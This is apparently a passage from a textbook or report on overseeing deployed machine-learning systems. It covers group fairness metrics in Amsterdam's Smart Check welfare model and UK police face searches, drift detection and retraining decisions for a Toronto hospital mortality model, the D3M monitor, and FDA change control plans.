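The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of applications with nothing wrong that the tool flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of applications needing investigation that it fails to flag. Calibration by group means that among applicants with the same score, such as 0.7, the same share need investigating in each group. The false discovery rate (FDR) is a rougher check that needs only the flags, and it measures the share of flagged applications that had nothing wrong.

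A tool usually can't equalise all of these. If b is the share of a group's applications that need investigating, then

FDR = (1 − b) × FPR / [(1 − b) × FPR + b × (1 − FNR)]

Suppose the tool has an FPR of 10 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both groups. If b is 10 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in the other, 53 per cent of the flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 23 per cent in the second. To make the flags equally reliable, the developers would have to accept different error rates for the two groups. The conflict disappears only if b is the same in both groups or the tool raises no false alarms.

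### Smart Check and its training data

Amsterdam faced this choice with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city released its code and documents after a public records request, and Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the technical analysis. The Pulitzer Center also published the MIT Technology Review article, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

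Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each application and refer suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It scored each application on 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

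The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. This doesn't prevent bias, because the remaining features can be correlated with the missing ones.

The training data were the results of 3,400 past investigations, so they excluded people who had never been investigated. More than half of the records were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would have learned that bias. Testing it against those investigators' labels would not fully reveal the bias, because some wrong flags would count as correct.

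### The bias before launch

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 in a trial without consequences for applicants, and its experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model, except for the false-negative rates, which can be calculated from the others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
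| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False-negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants when measured by the false-positive rate, but against Dutch applicants when measured by the false discovery rate, because their flags were more often wrong. The two measures give opposite results because the groups had different proportions of applicants labelled as needing investigation, an implied 47 per cent of the Dutch and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch.

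The city chose the measure in the last row, the false-positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The measure is practical because it requires labels only for the flagged applications, but it makes the bias look smaller. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged, compared with 70 per cent by the false-positive rate. The false-positive share equals the false-positive rate multiplied by (1 − b), so it is lower for a group in which more applications are thought to need investigating.

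Even on the city's measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before introducing a model, and found that the caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

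### Reweighting the data

The developers tried to correct the bias by weighting some training records more heavily than others. A common version of this technique chooses weights that make the share of positive labels the same in each group. Here is an invented set of 1,000 records, half of them labelled as worth investigating.

| Nationality | Records | Worth investigating | Weight if worth investigating | Weight if not |
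|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 600 | 240 (40%) | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 400 | 260 (65%) | 0.77 | 1.43 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful to the model. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

The reweighted model had almost the same false-positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's internal tests showed it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

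It is mathematically impossible to make groups equal on every measure at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in describing this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting, though, adds no information about the applicants, so it is more likely to move errors from one group to another.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

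The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot. (The register dates the pilot to April to July, and Lighthouse Reports to June to August.) This time, women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to the journalists' analysis, applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a difference the city had not checked for.

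Smart Check also failed at its main purpose. It increased the number of investigations, and its flags were hardly more likely than the caseworkers' to identify applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports attributes the increase to a threshold that was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where more than half of the cases were positive. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

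Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted to test for about another 12 months, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

The decision is easier to defend on usefulness than on fairness, because a model that causes more investigations without better results has no benefit to outweigh its bias. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions were biased against the same groups as the model in the pilot, according to the city's own analysis. The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still has the pre-pilot claim that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process.

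### How many people a group needs

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men. If the rate for women was 22 per cent higher, it wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. If it had wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the same ratio would arise by chance only about one time in 200. An overseer should therefore ask for the counts behind any ratio between groups.

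For a single rate p measured on n people, the Wilson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If the measured false-positive rate is 10 per cent, the interval depends on n as follows.

| People with nothing wrong in their application | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% |

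Data from 100 people are compatible with a rate of 6 per cent or 17 per cent. Comparing two groups takes more people. An analyst needs about 680 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 10 and 15 per cent. Only people with nothing wrong in their applications count towards that number.

### False alarms from testing many groups

The journalists asked for results on eight demographic splits: gender, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. If a model treats everyone equally, eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false alarm. The true figure is somewhat lower here because the splits overlap. The Bonferroni correction would lower the level for each test to 0.6 per cent, but the analyst would then need about 1,100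 people per group instead of 680. A sensible compromise is to choose a few groups in advance, because the law protects them or there is reason to expect a problem, and to treat surprises in other groups as leads to check on new data.

Overseers who choose groups in advance may miss one for which the system performs worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model reweighted by nationality could still discriminate against women with a migration background, or against such women in particular postcodes. Even five yes-or-no characteristics produce 242 possible groups, since each characteristic can be yes, no or ignored. Testing them all at the 5 per cent level would give about 12 false alarms on average, and many of the groups would be tiny.

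Software can search for failing groups that nobody has specified in advance. One approach is to train a small decision tree to predict which cases the model will get wrong, using characteristics such as age, site or type of scanner. Another is to cluster similar cases and look for clusters with many errors. These searches nearly always find a group that looks bad, so the analyst has to measure that group's error rate again on cases not used in the search. Staff can also find such groups by pooling their complaints, as Mayo Clinic staff did when they traced failures to the large images from new CT scanners.

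### When nobody records the groups

All these tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and many deployers do not collect that information or are not allowed to share it. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists the individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this arrangement could be a model for other audits. It worked imperfectly in Amsterdam, partly because the city couldn't recreate its original division between training and test data. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

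If a deployer has no data on group membership, it can ask a sample of people to volunteer the information, or guess it from names or postcodes. Guessing tends to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have false-positive rates of 10 and 20 per cent, and the guess is wrong for one person in five in each group. If wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured rates will be 12 and 18 per cent, a gap of six points instead of ten.

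### Police face searches

UK police use face-search software to compare a picture of an unknown person, such as one from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns the photographs whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tests the algorithm on pictures of 401 volunteers against a database of about 180,000 custody photographs.

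The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database wrongly returned at least one candidate. The last column shows how often a search for someone who was in the database found the right person.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Right person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
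| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the gap between the false match rates for Black and White subjects from 39 percentage points to about five, but increased the ratio between them from about 4 to more than 100. The larger ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the groups now differed in how often the software found the right person: 98 per cent of searches for Asian subjects, 91 per cent for White subjects and 87 per cent for Black subjects. A claim that the system is or isn't biased therefore means little unless it states the threshold.

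A false match can make someone in the database a suspect. Most of the wrong candidates belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search picture.

The test also shows why analysts should count people rather than pictures. The 60 Black women accounted for roughly 590 of the searches. If the searches had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9 per cent rate would be 1.2 points. The laboratory's figure is 2.6 points, because searches using pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together.

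The laboratory did not correct for testing many groups and considered it unnecessary to do so. A Bonferroni correction for its 12 main comparisons would lower the significance level to about 0.4 per cent. The differences in false matches between ethnic groups, and between Black women and Black men, would still be significant by a wide margin, but the overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 2.5 per cent, would no longer be significant.

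According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. They ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, though that fall alone doesn't show how many of the lost leads were correct. The Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says the system finds the right person over 99 per cent of the time in operational use. Based on results from the laboratory's pictures, that rate implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences in false matches were large.

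The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had not known about the problem despite regular contact with the Home Office, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the new algorithm made no errors on the same pictures at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, for example, it found the right person in 95.3 per cent of searches for Black men and 90.2 per cent of searches for Black women.

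A perfect score on 60 Black women is encouraging, but by the rule of three it is compatible with an error rate of up to 5 per cent for Black women. The test pictures were mostly of good quality, and the real database is about 100 times larger, so each search has more chances of a false match.

The Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in police use in early 2026. In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that the algorithm behind police searches was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Human review is supposed to catch such errors, but inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead and some did too little to corroborate it. The same month, the government announced new legal safeguards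 and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Checking fairness in a single case

Group error rates are known too late to help the person whose application an overseer is reviewing. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (Biewer, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor that checks one decision at a time. It is based on individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get similar results. The method comes from work on detecting hidden functions in software, such as those that manipulated diesel emissions tests.

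For a person with input x, the monitor generates many slightly altered inputs x′, runs the model P on each, and calculates a fairness score:

fairness score = f(distance between x and x′) − distance between P(x) and P(x′)

The function f sets how much the outputs may differ for inputs a given distance apart. The monitor searches for the altered input with the lowest score. If that score is negative, the model's outputs for two similar cases differ by more than f allows, and the overseer can examine both cases.

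With a model like Smart Check, the monitor might find that an applicant who scores 0.60, above the threshold for investigation, would score 0.40 with one fewer registered address. If f allows a difference of only 0.05 for such a small change, the fairness score is 0.05 − 0.20, or −0.15. The overseer could then consider whether an extra address is a good enough reason to investigate.

This check needs no labels, demographic records or minimum group size. It also doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, as long as the overseer can run the model many times. Someone still has to decide which people count as similar and how much difference to allow, and those judgements are as much moral and legal as technical. The search can miss an unfair comparison, so a positive score doesn't prove that the decision was fair.

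The monitor also cannot replace group error rates. Smart Check had no field for nationality, so the monitor could not have changed an applicant's nationality to see whether the score changed. If migrants typically have more registered addresses and each extra address raises the score only slightly, every comparison could pass even though the model wrongly flags migrants more often.

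## Deciding when to retrain: a mortality model in Toronto hospitals

In the model management stage, an overseer who has found drift, falling accuracy or too many errors for one group must decide whether retraining the model, which means fitting it again on newer data, would help. Retraining requires labels, computing power, testing and staff time, and it can produce a worse model. Many organisations therefore set retraining triggers, so that they don't have to decide during a problem when to consider retraining.

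### Four triggers

| Trigger | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, such as every quarter | A full retraining each time, needed or not | Faults that start between two dates |
| Fall in measured performance | Labels, and the wait for them | Recent or small declines, and losses in small groups |
| Detected drift | Staff time spent on harmless shifts | Concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged |
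| Known event, such as a new scanner | Someone has to report each event to the overseer | Changes that nobody announces |

A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan and budget for, but a fault that starts the day after a quarterly update will last three months.

Measured performance is the most direct evidence that a model needs replacing, but data on rare outcomes build up slowly. If 16 general medicine patients a month die within two weeks of admission to a hospital, and the share of them that the model flags falls from 70 to 55 per cent, the hospital would need around three months of data to distinguish that fall from chance.

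Drift tests on the inputs or scores don't need labels, so they can raise an alarm much sooner than checks that do. Known events, such as the software upgrade in Scottish breast screening, take even less work to use as triggers, and they have a definite date. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, a framework for hospitals, divides model maintenance into preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive approaches and recommends coordinating all four. It makes sense to combine triggers too, since each can catch faults that another would miss.

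### The Toronto model and its drift detector

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied a model that predicts whether a patient on a general medicine ward will die in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. The model, a neural network designed for sequences of data, makes a new prediction every 24 hours from 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports. For the main test, the researchers trained it on data from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2019 and 2020. Because the study used past records, no doctor acted on the predictions.

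The drift detector compares the model's scores for two sets of patients using maximum mean discrepancy, the same distance measure as in the Ontario X-ray study. It needs no labels when it runs. Subasri and colleagues chose this design after trying several others on artificial shifts, then tested it on changes a hospital might face. Three of these involved blood tests for markers of heart damage (troponin), heart failure (BNP) and blood clots (D-dimer).

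| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Sex of the patients | No |
| Age of the patients | Yes, for groups under 65, and more strongly the younger they were |
| Admission from a nursing home or an acute care institution | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals, February 2015 | No |
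| Change in the number of BNP tests at one hospital | Yes |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests at the same hospital | Yes |
| COVID-19, all pandemic patients together | No |
| COVID-19, in rolling two-week windows | Yes, in April 2020 |

The troponin result is a warning against retraining automatically after every known event. A hospital that had done so in February 2015 would have paid for a new model without any sign that it needed one. The BNP and D-dimer shifts are the opposite case. They came from a change in how many tests the hospital ran, not from new equipment, and an overseer who only waited for news of purchases and upgrades could easily have missed them. (The paper contradicts itself on which of these two changes came first.)

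Whether a shift is detectable can depend on the period examined. The first wave of COVID-19 produced a detectable shift in April 2020, but the researchers no longer detected it when they pooled all the pandemic patients.

The detector can only show that two groups of patients differ, so Subasri and colleagues afterwards used labels to measure whether the shifts had harmed the model's performance. The BNP and D-dimer shifts lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. The BNP shift lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the D-dimer shift lowered it by 0.11 for patients with tumours. The paper's margins of error appear to come from training the model five times with different random starting points. If so, they don't account for the small number of patients in some of these groups, and the exact figures for individual diseases should be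 read with some caution.

### Performance with and without updating

To test retraining, the researchers replayed the 18 months from March 2019 to August 2020 one day at a time, checking the most recent 14 days of patients for drift. They compared a model that never changed with several updating strategies. Some updated the model at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. Others updated it only after a drift alarm, using either recent data or all the data collected so far.

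Updating after a drift alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals. Subasri and colleagues report the best results with a p-value threshold of 0.01, 1,000 hospital stays in each drift test, and updates every 120 days on data from the previous 60 days, which allowed for late labels. They do not explain how a 120-day interval fits with updates triggered by an alarm. Training for longer at each update made the model perform worse, because it adapted too closely to recent patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

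During the pandemic, the updated model's AUROC was reportedly 0.44 higher than the unchanged model's (p = 0.007). This figure is hard to believe because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87 for the five disease groups that the paper describes in detail. The team also appears to have chosen the updating settings using the same 18 months of data on which it reported the result, which would make updating look better than it would on new data. The study is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but not of how much it helped.

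The study shows that the choice of data matters as well as the timing of retraining. Training on data from all seven hospitals improved the model at both academic and community hospitals. But when the researchers fine-tuned it with increasing amounts of community hospital data, its performance at academic hospitals kept getting worse. If a shift affects only some sites, the deployer may need a separate version for those sites.

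### Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A trigger based on drift would be more useful if it responded only to shifts that reduce accuracy. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is difficult, using the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. The shop runs a campaign aimed at young people, and its customers become younger, but the model still works. Then a competitor targets the same age group, and the shop's young customers begin to leave in a way the model did not learn. Both events cause input drift, and a monitor without labels cannot distinguish the one that made the predictions wrong.

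Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models agree on cases where the training data determine the answer, so a change in the mix of familiar cases makes little difference. They may disagree on unfamiliar cases, and then the hospital has no good reason to trust the one it happens to use.

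D3M works in three steps:

1. **Train.** The developers build the deployed model with a final layer that learns a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average gives the model's prediction. Random draws from the range act as alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a random sample of m cases from reference data that were not used in training. It draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and calculates how often each differs from the deployed model's. It records the highest rate of disagreement, then repeats the process with new samples until it has 1,000 of these maximum rates.
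3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the maximum rate for m new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if this rate is at or above, for example, the 95th percentile of the rates from step 2.

With ŷ for an alternative model's prediction and ȳ for the deployed model's, the quantity that D3M tracks is

maximum disagreement = max over alternatives of (number of cases where ŷ ≠ ȳ) / m

In a hypothetical example with samples of 200 patients, the maximum disagreement stays below 6 per cent in 95 of every 100 reference samples. One month the hospital admits more middle-aged patients, and the maximum disagreement is 5 per cent, so there is no alarm. Later the hospital opens a ward for very old patients. The maximum disagreement rises to 15 per cent, and the overseer gets an alarm before anyone knows which of these patients will die.

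### What D3M assumes

The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for any input stays the same, so it does not cover concept drift. In the online shop, D3M could ignore the harmless campaign, but the theory does not guarantee that it would detect the competitor's.

Even without concept drift, the theory does not establish that a D3M alarm means real harm, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Nguyen and colleagues show that if accuracy falls, at least one well-fitting alternative model must disagree more on the new data. They also want to show the reverse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, but for this they require the disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). Here ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new data. Disagreement between two fixed models is such an event, so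 its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition can never hold when there is a shift.

The paper also describes a case in which D3M fails no matter how much data it gets. If the deployed model is poorly trained, the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on the reference data that a harmful shift does not raise the maximum. Deployers therefore can't use D3M to make up for a weak model.

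### D3M on benchmarks and hospital data

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets with shifts known to reduce accuracy. In the first, a model trained to diagnose heart disease in patients from Cleveland and Hungary was tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The second, CIFAR-10.1, is a newly collected set of everyday pictures. The third, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. The table shows how often D3M detected the shift.

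| New cases in each test | Heart disease | Everyday pictures | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

D3M found almost every shift when it had 200 cases. With 50 or fewer, its results on heart disease varied widely between runs, and an earlier method, Detectron, did better in most comparisons. But Detectron needs the original training data and has to train more models for each test. D3M requires neither, which is an advantage for a hospital that can't keep sensitive training data on the monitoring system.

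These detection rates are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the same shifts. D3M is sensitive to its settings, and a hospital doesn't know in advance which shift it will face. The researchers also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10 per cent on reference data, but a hospital could apply that filter before launch.

The hospital test used an unnamed dataset of more than 200,000 general medicine patients at seven hospitals, again to predict death within 14 days. The dataset closely resembles the Toronto data, and two of the researchers worked on both studies. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on older records and applied it to later half-years, its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. The later half-years included the first year of the pandemic, so the stable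 performance is another reason to doubt that the unchanged Toronto model's performance fell close to chance, although a half-yearly average could hide a bad month.

To test a harmful shift, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the test data. The model's performance fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change. This was an easy test, since the death rate was 0.8 per cent in the younger group and 7.8 per cent in the older one. D3M's main advantage in the hospital data was fewer false alarms, which could prevent a lot of unnecessary retraining.

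*Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach for wireless networks, where true labels are also scarce. One of its two proposed detectors treats the deployed model's most confident predictions on new data as labels, trains a small model on them, and compares its learning with that of a similar model trained on the original data. A large gap is the signal to retrain. The two detectors outperformed three standard drift tests, but the drift in these comparisons came mainly from new classes, such as locations the model had never seen. If a model is confidently wrong about familiar classes, the detector might miss the problem, because the small model could learn the wrong labels easily.

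### A decline that retraining did not stop

Retraining may not solve the problem even when an alarm is correct. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) took a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions in date order, trained a fraud detector on the first 60 per cent, and divided the rest into four equal windows. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which looks for transactions that are easy to separate from the others and does not learn from fraud labels. Ozechi kept this version unchanged and trained four others, each on one of the later windows.

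Ozechi measured performance mainly by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, with recall, the share of frauds that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Between the first and last windows, F1 fell by 24 to 30 per cent, depending on the model. The unchanged detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining kept F1 6.4 to 9.5 per cent above the unchanged detector's, but the retrained models declined too.

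Some of these comparisons could not occur in practice, because Ozechi also tested retrained models on windows earlier than their training data. For example, the best result in the first window came from a model trained on the third. A more realistic comparison is in the last window, where the same model scored 0.22 and the unchanged one 0.20, even though the retrained model had only a sixth as much training data.

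The fraud rate fell from 4.32 per cent in the first window to 3.75 per cent in the last, which explains part of the decline because precision tends to fall when fraud is rarer. If the unchanged detector had still caught the same share of frauds and wrongly flagged the same share of honest transactions, its F1 would have fallen only to about 0.25 or 0.26.

Tests detected no concept drift, but between 54 and 70 per cent of the input features had shifted significantly in each window. A simple drift trigger would have prompted retraining every time, with a small improvement each time. Ozechi also trained a different kind of model on the fraud labels, and its AUROC did not fall significantly. AUROC can hide problems at the threshold, but the result suggests a bank in this position should consider changing the type of model before retraining again.

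Retraining can also create more work if the deployer has to explain its decisions. Explanations generated for the old detector were less faithful to the retrained detectors than new explanations were, so a bank would have to regenerate them after each update.

### Whether retraining pays

A deployer that can put a price on errors can compare the cost of retraining with what it saves. Let C be the cost of retraining, e the number of extra errors a month, c the cost of each error and r the share of the extra errors that the new model removes. Then

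months to pay back = C / (r × e × c)

Suppose a fraud detection system makes 50 extra errors a month and each costs 40 euros, for a total of 2,000 euros a month. Retraining that costs 6,000 euros would pay for itself in three months if it removed all the extra errors.

| Extra errors removed | Saving per month | Time to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| All | €2,000 | 3 months |
| Half | €1,000 | 6 months |
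| A tenth | €200 | 30 months |

The improvement also has to last long enough. If the shift ends on its own after two months, even a perfect new model saves only 4,000 euros, and the deployer loses 2,000 overall. If the improvement lasts a year, retraining is worthwhile at 13 or more extra errors a month.

The number of extra errors is usually an estimate. Suppose the deployer handles 2,000 cases a month, checks 200 of them at random and finds 15 errors instead of the usual 10. That suggests 50 extra errors a month, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to more than 120. Checking more cases before retraining would probably be worth the cost.

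At the same costs, retraining every quarter comes to 24,000 euros a year. A daily drift test with a p-value threshold of 0.01 raises an alarm on about four days a year even if nothing has changed. Retraining automatically after each alarm would cost about 22,000 euros a year for these false alarms alone. Spending an hour investigating each alarm would cost much less.

This rule suits fraud detection better than medicine. A hospital would struggle to put a price on failing to recognise a dying patient. It might instead set a minimum performance, such as flagging at least 65 per cent of patients who die, and act when evidence shows that the model has fallen below it.

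### When retraining makes things worse

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that the right remedy for a shift depends on its type, so detecting the shift is not enough. Retraining is likely to be the wrong remedy in at least three situations.

The first is corrupted data. Suppose a laboratory changes the unit of its glucose results without telling anyone. A model retrained on the new values may work well, but it will be wrong again once someone finds the mistake and restores the old unit. Repairing the data feed avoids both problems.

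Retraining can also come too late for a short-lived shift. The Toronto detector found the COVID-19 shift in April 2020. Labels for those patients would have taken at least two weeks, and Subasri and colleagues allowed up to 60 days for labels and reporting. A model trained on first-wave patients might therefore have gone into use in June, when the wards looked different. For such cases, Leest and colleagues suggest switching temporarily to a simpler model. If a shift recurs, such as a seasonal one, they suggest restoring an earlier version of the model that suited it.

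In the third situation, people act on the model's predictions and so change the labels. Suppose a mortality model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care. Doctors respond to the warnings and save 20 of those 40. The records show 20 deaths among 100 flagged patients, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk. A trigger based on measured performance may then prompt retraining, and the new model will learn that patients like these have a 20 per cent risk of death. If that is below the threshold for a warning, similar patients will not get the extra care in future.

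Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this process with about 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. After a single retraining, their mortality model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. A mortality model they built after a kidney injury model was in use lost 8 to 15 per cent, because acting on the kidney model's warnings had changed the outcomes the mortality model learned from. They found no updating method that worked in every case. They advise recording when staff use a model's predictions, so that analysts can later identify the patients whose treatment it may have changed.

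These were simulations, and the size of the effect in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors follow the warnings and how well the treatment works. But the direction of the effect is a problem for any automatic retraining trigger, because a model may look less accurate as it helps to save more lives.

### Automatic retraining or human approval

In all three situations, someone who knows the hospital or business could see that retraining was a mistake. Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022), in *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, interviewed 13 practitioners from fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. The interviewees treated drift as a sign that a model might need retraining, but they did not want the monitoring system to start retraining automatically. They wanted information and suggestions to help people decide. One called updating a model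 without monitoring "too risky", because nobody would know whether the new version worked as intended.

They also disliked unnecessary alerts. One said they would be angry if they were woken at midnight for drift that did not exist, and another described an app whose use rose every weekend, which could trigger a false drift alert. The group was small and averaged 2.7 years' experience in the field, and two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells monitoring software. Still, their preference makes sense given how many drift alarms turn out to be harmless.

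One weakness of human approval is that the person on call may know little about the model. Leest and colleagues propose having experts describe in advance which events could affect the model, how each would change the inputs, and what to do about it. For example, a marketing team might expect a campaign to bring the average age of new customers to about 18. When the monitor detects drift, the software calculates which of these events best fits the data and shows the engineer the likely causes. It can also carry out the prepared response automatically if the match is strong enough. So far, Leest and colleagues have tested the idea only on simulated events, and it can't help with an event that no expert thought of.

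Regulators of medical AI have taken a similar approach, in which people decide in advance which changes are acceptable. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since a change in the law in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things in a plan:

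- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests that a new version must pass and the way users will receive it
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. Subasri and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper, write that the rules do not clearly define what may change in a system that keeps learning, but the plans have since partly resolved this.

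The guidance allows automatic changes and changes that a person must approve. It also allows different versions for different sites, which could suit a model that needs separate training for academic and community hospitals. For a mortality model, a plan might permit retraining on recent patients with the same inputs, and require the new version to match the old one on a fixed set of cases and in each large disease group. A manufacturer could run those tests automatically, but they would not reveal whether earlier warnings had changed the labels. The protocol would therefore also need a person to check how staff had used the model. A change outside the plan, such as adding a blood test to the inputs in response to an unexpected disease, may still need a new application to the FDA.

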